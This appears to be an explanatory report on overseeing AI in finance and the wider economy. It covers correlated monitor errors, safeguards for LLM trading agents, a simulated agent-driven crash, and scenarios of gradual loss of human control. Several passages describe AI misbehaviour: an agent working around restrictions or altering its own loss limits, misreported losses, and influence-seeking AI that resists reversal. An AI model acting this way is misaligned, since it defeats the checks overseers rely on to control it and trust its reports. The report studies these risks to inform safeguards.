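The last row of the table shows what happens if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the system it watches. This could well happen, because LLMs' errors are correlated. The AI manager that Anthropic appointed over its shopkeeping agent had many of the agent's blind spots, and Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In a response to the FSB, the consultancy MSP Advisory proposed making "decorrelation" a design requirement whenever AI oversees AI.

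Buying the monitor from another supplier may not be enough, because different companies' models can share errors too. Giving the monitor different information probably helps more. Anthropic's monitor sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A bank's monitor could check bounced payments and complaints in the weeks after a cut, instead of the data that led to the cut. This would reveal some errors too late for the first bakery but in time for others, and it would miss customers who never complain.

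People can also approve rules instead of individual decisions. In one of the FSB's case studies, a bank's agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, and staff approve every rule before the bank uses it. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though nobody knows how much of that was due to the staff's checks. Each rule can apply to millions of payments, so staff have time to spend an hour on one, but a bad rule they approve can affect just as many.

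Whichever method a bank chooses, it needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors. The FSB suggests investigating people who approve everything, but approval rates barely distinguish good reviewers from bad ones when errors are rare. If 1% of decisions are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a useless one approves 100%. A better test is to add known errors to the queue, as some airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A reviewer who catches 28 of 40 planted errors probably catches between about 55% and 85% of real ones, if they are equally hard to spot.

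### Utah's acne prescriptions

A firm can also start by checking everything and then check less as evidence builds up. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after the AI has made them, and then checks a weekly sample.

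To show how much these checks could reveal, the table gives the chance that at least one error occurs among the first 100 or 500 patients at different error rates.

| True error rate | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 cases, Utah can be fairly sure that the error rate is below 3%. If she finds none in 500 cases, it can be fairly sure that the rate is below 0.6%. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases.) This assumes that the doctor spots every error. If she spots only 70% of them, the limit after 500 cases rises to about 0.9%. If Nolla then changes the model, these limits apply only to the old version.

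The weekly samples are meant to catch later problems, and larger samples catch them faster. If the doctor checks 20 cases a week and the error rate rises to 5%, she has a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If the rate rises only to 1%, she needs 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, about 150 patients will have received a wrong prescription by then.

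That may be acceptable for acne, since the wrong cream will usually at worst irritate the skin or fail to work, and the patient can stop using it. For a drug that could kill someone, a state might want to know that fatal errors happen less than once in 10,000 prescriptions. To be confident of that, it would need about 30,000 prescriptions without a fatal error, which would take a doctor 1,000 hours to review at two minutes each.

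## Which automatic safeguards contain a failure, and when do they fail?

A doctor who checks a weekly sample of prescriptions may need months to notice a problem. Knight Capital's software lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes, so brokers and exchanges also use safeguards that can work before anyone notices a problem. One is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading or another process when a measure such as price reaches a set limit.

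### Where each safeguard acts

An AI agent's order to sell shares passes through the fund's own software and a broker before it reaches an exchange. Safeguards can stop it at each of these points.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it does | Needs the AI's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction such as "stop after a 3% loss" | The AI's prompt | Asks the AI to stop trading | Yes |
| Position and loss limits | The fund's order software | Reject orders once the fund holds or has lost too much | No |
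| Pre-trade checks | The broker | Reject orders above a set size or credit limit | No |
| Pause for one share | The exchanges | Stops trading in that share for a few minutes | No |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges | Stops trading in all shares | No |
| Kill switch | The fund, broker or exchange | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | No |

An instruction can fail because the AI misjudges the situation, reads a manipulated news report or takes several minutes to respond. A limit in separate software still works in these cases if the AI can't change it. An agent that manages the fund's servers might be able to change it, and Claude sometimes worked around restrictions in Anthropic's tests. The limit should also use the broker's record of losses, because a limit based on the agent's own reports works only if the agent cooperates.

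### Checks at the broker

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach an exchange. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their unfilled orders.

These checks work only if they block orders, as Knight found out in 2012. Citigroup had a similar problem in May 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold it in small pieces, and $1.4 billion had been sold by the time the trader cancelled the order. British regulators found that Citigroup had no hard block to reject the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a long list of warnings without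 reading them all.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

After the crash of October 1987, the Brady Commission recommended market-wide trading halts, and American exchanges introduced them a year later. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as covid-19 spread, and the index didn't fall as far as 13% on any of them.

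China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in an index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index reached the 5% limit, then reached the 7% limit within about seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January, it fell 5% in the first 15 minutes and reached 7% within two minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

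A trading halt can cause the selling it is meant to prevent. An investor who needs cash by the evening can't risk a closed market, so she sells when the index is down 6%. If enough investors do the same, the index falls 7% and the market closes. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator conceded that it played some part. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, and many people expected large shareholders to sell as soon as a temporary ban on their sales expired.

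The evidence from other markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied shares in Taiwan, which could then move by at most 7% a day. They found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where panic selling would appear. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms concluded that the trading halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule.

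The distance between the limits that trigger trading halts may affect how well the halts work. In China, the limit that ended trading for the day was two percentage points beyond the one that triggered a short pause. American exchanges had halted the whole market only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. The limits were then less than three points apart, and prices reached the second about 25 minutes after trading reopened. In March 2020 the limits were six points apart, and prices never reached the second. These are very few cases, but investors plausibly have less reason to hurry when the next limit is far away.

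### Pausing one share at a time

In the Flash Crash of 2010, some shares briefly traded at one cent, but the market-wide halt was not triggered because it then required the market to fall 10%. US exchanges therefore added a pause for individual shares, whose current version is called Limit Up-Limit Down. Under this rule, a large company's share normally can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

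A pause in trading one share can disrupt the pricing of another. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper. They couldn't work out that value while some of those shares weren't trading, and several funds fell far below what their holdings were worth. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq help traders settle on a new price, but that trading afterwards is more volatile and expensive.

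### What designers of trading agents leave out

Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents and tested which safeguards would contain them. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the LLM, which took over four minutes per decision in the fastest configuration of TradingAgents, a popular design. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the LLM. One release lacks both the risk-monitoring agent and the loss limit that its paper describes.

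This is weak evidence about agents that trade real money. None of the published code can place an order, so a firm would have to add that part and might add limits too. Its broker's checks would also apply. But banks don't seem especially well prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals that found 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

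The three LLMs that sold everything after the fake Emulex press release reacted differently to other news. Each managed 300 shares and, in half of the cases, saw an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought.

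The LLMs resisted some hoaxes. Luna almost always kept its shares when shown the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, usually on the grounds that the report was unconfirmed. Gemini often recognised the hoax and sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but it sold in 96% when the researchers changed the name to "the President". Its resistance probably came from memorised knowledge of this hoax rather than an assessment of whether the story was plausible, so it would not help against a new one.

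### Which safeguards stopped the simulated crashes?

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way the LLMs had. The table shows the average maximum percentage fall in the price with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek. In the first test, an attacker posts the fake report. In the others, there is no attack, but someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes or 220,000 over five. The larger sale causes a crash about the size of the one in 2010 even without agents.

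| Safeguard | Fake report | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause for one share | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze and limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

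The increase in the crash's depth from 9.2% to 17.3% depends on the model. With 400 Gemini agents, the crash deepened only to 10.8%, and with Luna agents it did not deepen at all.

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake report, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the pause starts only when the price falls 5% below its average over the last five minutes. If a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, that average falls to $96.80 and the limit to $91.96, so the price never quite reaches the limit. A sudden drop to $92 would trigger the pause immediately.

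The order freeze blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Neither uses the LLM. With each of the three models, the two safeguards together prevented the agents from causing or deepening a crash.

A loss limit can also make matters much worse if it sells the shares instead of just stopping the agent. Many investors use such an order, called a stop-loss. In 400 of the 450 simulated runs with stop-losses, the price fell by more than half, because each round of selling took more agents past their limits. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same way in 1987. But just stopping isn't always possible, because a lender may insist on selling shares that were bought with borrowed money.

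The freeze can also be triggered when nothing is wrong. In calm trading, the Gemini agents' own orders set it off 2.4 times an hour, which would keep them from trading for about 24 minutes of every hour. A less sensitive setting reduced this to 1.5 times an hour. For DeepSeek agents, the same change reduced the rate from 0.6 to 0.2.

### What does the simulation assume?

The simulated market always has buyers because some traders know the share is worth $100 and buy more the further its price falls below that. Freezing the agents gives these traders time to restore the price. In 2010 many of the firms that normally bought had withdrawn, so freezing some sellers would have helped less.

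The timing of the agents' decisions also matters. In the main tests, every agent decided once every four minutes. When each agent instead had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the fake report in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. It also took more agents to cause a crash when they split their sales into several orders.

The number of agents needed to crash the price grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way.

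The simulation also cannot show a magnet effect. The LLMs had no information that trading might pause, so they had no reason to sell before a pause. An agent in a real market could read the exchange's rules and work out how close the price was to the limit. If its owner had told it to avoid being trapped in a falling share, it might sell before the pause, and faster than the investors in China did.

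A broker is probably the best place for the freeze. Each simulated agent held $30,000 of shares, which no sensible limit on a single customer would block, but 400 of them together held $12 million. A broker could add up the orders that its customers' agents send for one share and slow them down when the total grows unusually fast. If the customers were spread over ten brokers, each broker would see only part of the total.

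### Could a regulator stop all the AI traders?

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She raised this as a research question and did not announce a plan.

A switch that stopped only AI trading would have to identify AI orders. European firms already label orders that come from trading algorithms, but an order that a person places on an LLM's advice would not carry that label. Halting all trading avoids this problem but also stops the people who would have bought. The company that supplies a faulty model could switch it off, but this could also cut off thousands of unrelated firms that use the model to answer customers or write software.

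Regulators would also need to know when to use the switch. In its July 2026 stability report, the Bank of England asks whether regulators have the data, warning signs and powers to contain the combined actions of many AI traders.

The Bank has begun to test some of this. In April it told Parliament that it was running AI scenarios and simulations and rejected a committee's view that its approach was "wait-and-see", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its firmest plans concern cyberattacks and outages. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 cyber and operational stress test will include the most advanced AI models, and that in December 2026 financial authorities will practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once.

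It is less certain that the Bank of England will test AI trading. The Bank also runs exercises in which banks, insurers and funds explain how they would respond to a shock and to each other's actions. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise. Because fund managers who can explain their own response to a crisis may not know how their AI agents would respond, the Bank would learn more by running the agents in a simulated market, if firms were willing to hand them over.

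### The cost of stopping

A fund can usually stop trading for ten minutes without much harm, but many other systems are harder to stop. Suppose a bank's AI checks a million payments a day for fraud and starts to block 2% of the genuine ones, or about 20,000 a day. Switching the AI off would force the bank to either hold every payment or let them all through unchecked.

This makes people reluctant to use a kill switch. If stopping costs £1 million and leaving a real fault running costs £20 million, the bank should stop once it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 5%. Keeping an older fraud check ready to take over might cut the cost of stopping to £200,000, which would lower that threshold to 1%. A good fallback therefore lets a bank act earlier and on weaker evidence.

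Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack or other disruption. She based the idea on Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which keeps a shared network of bank branches working during blackouts. She also suggested that key firms might need completely separate backup systems. Such arrangements would help after an AI failure too, but only if the backup doesn't use the same AI model or cloud service. A bank that takes over for another also needs spare capacity. If it normally serves five million customers and suddenly has ten million, it may manage cash withdrawals and card payments but not loan applications.

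### Keeping agent markets at a distance

It may be easier to limit how far a failure can spread than to stop it once it has started. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, considers markets in which AI agents trade mainly with each other. The paper classifies these markets by whether people designed them on purpose and by their permeability, or how freely they connect to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, highly permeable agent economy to emerge without a plan, and they argue that people should design these markets deliberately in order to steer them.

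For example, delivery firms' agents could trade delivery slots for credits, and the market's operator could cap the credits that a firm may convert into pounds each day. If a bug made slot prices soar, each firm's losses in pounds could not exceed the cap. This would work without the agents' cooperation, because the operator controls the exchange of credits for money.

If the agents bid for the wrong slots and a bakery's flour arrived late, the cap would not help the bakery. Money is only one of the connections between such a market and the human economy, and a market with no connections would be safe but useless. Firms would also press for a higher cap whenever the market was doing well. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework rather than an experiment, so it remains unclear how much separation would be enough.

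### Could hiring, pricing or office work have a circuit breaker?

Some firms outside finance already have their own limits. A software company can release an update gradually and reverse it automatically if errors rise, and a shop can set a maximum price for its pricing program. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon apparently had no maximum. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price slightly below the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until a textbook about flies was listed for more than $23 million.

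Hiring has no equivalent of a market-wide trading halt. Every order for a share goes through an exchange, which can detect trouble from price data within seconds and stop trading. Employers make hiring decisions separately, and rejected applicants rarely learn why. A hiring halt would also do more harm than a trading halt, since a month without hiring would leave many people without pay.

A circuit breaker for these activities could therefore stop the AI's changes and let the activity continue. Shops could keep yesterday's prices, and employers could return to last month's version of a hiring model. Austria has a related rule for petrol stations, which may cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. The rule applies whether a person or a program sets the price.

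Choosing what should trigger such a pause is difficult. Suppose an employer gets 500 applications a week and normally shortlists about 100 people. Chance alone would take the shortlist below 73 only about once in 14 years, so a trigger set there would rarely cause a false alarm. It would quickly detect a fault that halved the shortlist. But if the model began to reject everyone over 55, who normally made up five of the 100, the shortlist would shrink only to about 95. To detect that, the employer would have to track results for each age group over many weeks.

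For office agents, a firm could count deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. But a single command can delete a database, so the firm needs to block the most destructive actions rather than just count them.

A safeguard triggered by case volume works poorly when managers want volume to rise. Australia's Robodebt scheme increased the number of cases about fiftyfold, which would have exceeded almost any limit, but officials had planned the increase and would presumably have raised the limit. A better trigger would be the share of debts that an independent reviewer finds to be wrong in a random sample.

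No employer can measure how many applicants are rejected everywhere they apply, because each sees only its own decisions. The supplier of a widely used hiring system may see decisions for hundreds of employers, so it is the closest equivalent to a stock exchange. But the supplier earns money when the system runs, so a regulator might have to set a limit on how many applicants are rejected everywhere and require the supplier to report when it is reached.

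## Could an economy run by AI slip out of human control without any single failure?

Some researchers worry that people could end up with little say over where the economy is going, even if every AI system did its job and every firm that used one made money. This would set off no alarm, because safeguards such as circuit breakers respond to falling prices or mounting errors.

### Getting what can be measured

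Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI learns by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented. If it uses AI to reduce reported crimes, the AI might improve patrols, or it might make complaints harder to file if that lowers the count more.

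At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to eventually become too complicated for them. They would then use AI to correct the measures, and judge that AI by another measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

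Christiano also described a faster ending, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them. A war or cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. He presented both endings as what happens if researchers fail to align AI, meaning to make it try to do what its users want, but neither ending requires anyone to build AI with bad intentions.

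### A process that no firm steers

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more of the blame on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software to advise managers, who soon let it direct their staff because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until a network of factories, builders and utilities can run without people. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". In the end, the network uses up farmland, water and other things that people need but machines don't.

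Critch told the story several times, with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries follow. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would change little if competition still pushed all the others.

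Christiano objected that an aligned firm could automate fully, compete as hard as any other and still use its wealth as its shareholders wished, so something in Critch's story must be misaligned. Critch answered with a board that holds regular meetings to check its AI chief executive's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one holding them.

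How fast careful firms would disappear depends on how much their care slows their growth, which nobody has measured. Suppose careful and careless firms each start with half of a market. If careless firms grow by 5% a year and careful ones by 3%, careless firms will have two thirds of the market after 36 years. If careful firms grow by 4.9% instead, that will take more than 700 years. Christiano thinks preserving human values would put firms at only a very small disadvantage. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks that firms with no aim except growth could have a large advantage early on.

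### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people only because they needed people to function, and might stop doing so if that need disappeared. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and it can't ignore them if they strike or refuse to pay taxes. In the United States, payroll and individual income taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, a government could collect much of its money from a few companies that owned data centres.

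Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments also need less from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A government's need for its citizens is therefore probably one of several things that support democracy.

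Kulveit and colleagues also expect people who lose influence in one area to be less able to defend it in another. For example, a state that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to agree if voters asked it to protect their jobs. AI might also produce much of the news and advice that shaped what voters asked for.

All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed. Every bank's AI might do what its board wants, while every board wants to keep up with rival banks. Kulveit said in reply to a critic that he assumed an institution's AI would serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge.

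The premises differ a lot in how well evidence supports them:

| Premise | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people | Forecast | AI does many office tasks, but few whole jobs |
| Competition rewards those who delegate decisions to AI | Partly empirical | Firms are delegating more, but nobody knows how much careful firms lose |
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Empirical, disputed | Studies of oil states disagree |
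| Ownership, votes and laws can't take the place of that need | Conjecture | None directly |
| People won't be able to agree on a response in time | Conjecture | Mixed evidence from other shared problems |

### Do owners and voters keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, criticised the argument. He says that people without wages can still own the companies, the data centres and what they produce. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%.

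This would not help everyone equally, since the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that households own. Davidson therefore expects power to pass to a small number of people rather than be lost by humanity as a whole. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, everybody losing control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

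Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that owners can lose control even if the legal form survives. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the king, who now has very little say over how it is spent. A reader of the exchange pointed out that English kings noticed when they were losing their powers. Charles I fought a civil war over them and was executed. Later monarchs peacefully gave up much of what remained, but they knew what had happened to Charles. If owners behaved like kings, somebody would probably resist, and the change would be less quiet than the argument suggests.

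Owners would also be more vulnerable than they are today. An owner who loses her savings can start again if she can still work, but not if she depended entirely on dividends.

In response to the worry that AI could disempower people, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about how to hold AI agents liable, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments have used such powers against profitable software, as in the RealPage case. But legal powers can take a long time to work. Robodebt ran for more than two years after the first ruling against it, even though it could still be stopped. A delay like that would matter more if the state came to depend on an AI system for its revenue or defence.

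### Could people stop it in time?

Davidson argues that a slow change gives people time to study it and respond. Aligned AI could warn leaders that they were about to lose control and help them reach an agreement. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Two countries may each have an AI that could negotiate a treaty, but neither AI could trust the other without inspecting how it was trained, and both countries would refuse an inspection for fear of giving away secrets. People may also come to believe that handing over control is a good thing. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected but still thought such a loss of control unlikely. Competition law also restricts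 agreements between rival companies, including some that would slow them all down for good reasons.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Klarna and Ford brought people back after automating too much because automation had disappointed them. Their reversals are weaker evidence against the argument than they may seem, since the argument is about automation that works well for the firm using it. A better counterexample would be a firm that gave up a profitable system because of its effect on everyone else. RealPage is not one, because it changed its software only after a lawsuit.

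People may also have only a limited time to reverse these changes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that they would eventually be unable to, because almost all the actors in the world would be AI systems that opposed doing so. This again assumes misaligned AI. If the systems were obedient, the opposition would have to come from people who profited from them or depended on them.

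History offers some reassurance. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that automation would soon break the link between jobs and incomes. American unemployment was about 5% that year and fell to 3.5% by 1969, as people moved into work that machines couldn't do. The economist Wassily Leontief pointed to a less comforting precedent in 1983, when he compared workers to horses. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because engines eventually did nearly everything that horses had been paid for, so to speak, in oats. (Horses didn't own shares or vote.)

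Which precedent fits depends on how capable AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at many jobs, employers and governments would continue to need them.

### Would lost wages crash the economy?

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a more dramatic story, an essay by its founder, James Van Geelen, and the entrepreneur Alap Shah, written as if in June 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that in the essay, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% by then, and the loss of office jobs has trapped the economy in a spiral of falling prices. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, close to the American peak of 10% in 2009. The essay's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence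 Crisis*, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

Brady (2026) sums up the idea as AI that is fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand. Suppose firms use AI to replace workers who earned $100 billion a year and spent $90 billion of it. The firms' owners receive the $100 billion as profit but spend only $40 billion. Shops and restaurants then sell $50 billion less, so they cut costs too, perhaps by buying more AI, and more people lose their jobs.

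This spiral can happen only if wages fall so fast, or the policy response is so weak, that nothing else makes up for the lost spending. If firms spend $50 billion of the new profits on data centres, total spending doesn't fall, although builders and chip makers gain what restaurants lose. Cheaper production may also lower prices, so customers can buy more with the same money. A central bank can cut interest rates, and a government can tax profits and support people who have lost their jobs.

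Economists made a similar case at the time. Their main objection was that productivity booms have historically led to growth (Cingari, 2026, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*). According to Fortune, Frank Flight of the large trading firm Citadel Securities used current economic data to dispute the scenario. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared investors' reaction with the panic over a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

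Workers can wait decades to share in the gains from a boom, though. The historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The economy still did not collapse for lack of demand, because owners invested much of their profit, and this counts against the crash Citrini describes.

The crash would also be easier to notice than the slow loss of control. Unemployment above 10% would be obvious to voters and would probably lead governments to act, whereas Christiano's story depends on prosperity making it hard to see what is wrong.

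### What do the current figures show?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). The upward revision reflected consumer spending, as well as business investment driven by the AI build-out. The economy doesn't seem short of demand. But the scenario is set in 2028, so it could still happen, and the figures don't show how much demand would remain if companies stopped building data centres.

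Critch and Christiano both expect the economy to boom while people lose control, so growth is a poor measure of whether that is happening. It is also a poor measure of how useful AI is, because official statistics count a new data centre as output when a company builds it, even if the AI inside never does any valuable work.

Productivity is a better indicator of how much work AI has taken over. If firms could replace 5% of their workers and produce as much as before, output per worker would rise by about 5.3%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range over the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. So there is no sign yet that AI is replacing people across the whole economy. AI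 could still be adding a few tenths of a percentage point to productivity growth, which would be hard to detect because growth normally varies by more than that.

Labour's share of income is the evidence that best fits the pessimists' arguments. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The share for all of 2026 is on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

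Workers can earn more even as their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 105 and pay rises from 50 to 52, workers get 4% more while their share drops from 50% to 49.5%. Labour's share was well above 55% in 1970, and most of the decline since then came before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, among other things. The measure leaves out most income from self-employment. It also counts the wear on equipment as part of national income, so chips that become obsolete within a few years can lower labour's share without making anyone richer.

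Even if AI were causing the whole decline in labour's share, the decline would be slow. At half a percentage point a year, the share would not fall to a quarter until about 2075. According to the argument about institutions, it would fall much faster once AI can do most jobs, which can't be tested with the figures for 2026.

### What would make the argument more or less convincing?

Several things that people can already observe, or could start to measure, would help:

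| What to watch | More convincing if | Less convincing if |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour and jobs | Output per hour grows by over 4% a year for several years while employment falls | Growth stays near 2% although most firms use AI |
| Firms that keep people in charge of major decisions | They steadily lose customers to firms that don't | They keep their customers or charge more because people trust them |
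| Government revenue | It shifts from wages to a few AI companies, and services for citizens get worse | It shifts, but services and political rights survive |
| Profitable systems that harm outsiders | They stay in use after the harm is clear | Owners, courts or governments stop them |
| Companies run largely by AI | Boards can't overrule the AI without halting the business | Boards overrule it regularly, and staff practise working without it |

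Trust protects careful firms only if customers can tell which firms are careful. Regulators could help by requiring large companies to publish which decisions a person can still reverse and how often people reverse them.

Researchers would need to watch the people at the top to tell a concentration of power from a loss of control by everyone. For example, a chief executive or minister might order a largely automated organisation to give up something profitable, against its AI's advice. If the organisation complies, a few people still hold power. If such orders repeatedly fail despite the leaders' legal authority, Davidson's main objection would be much weaker.
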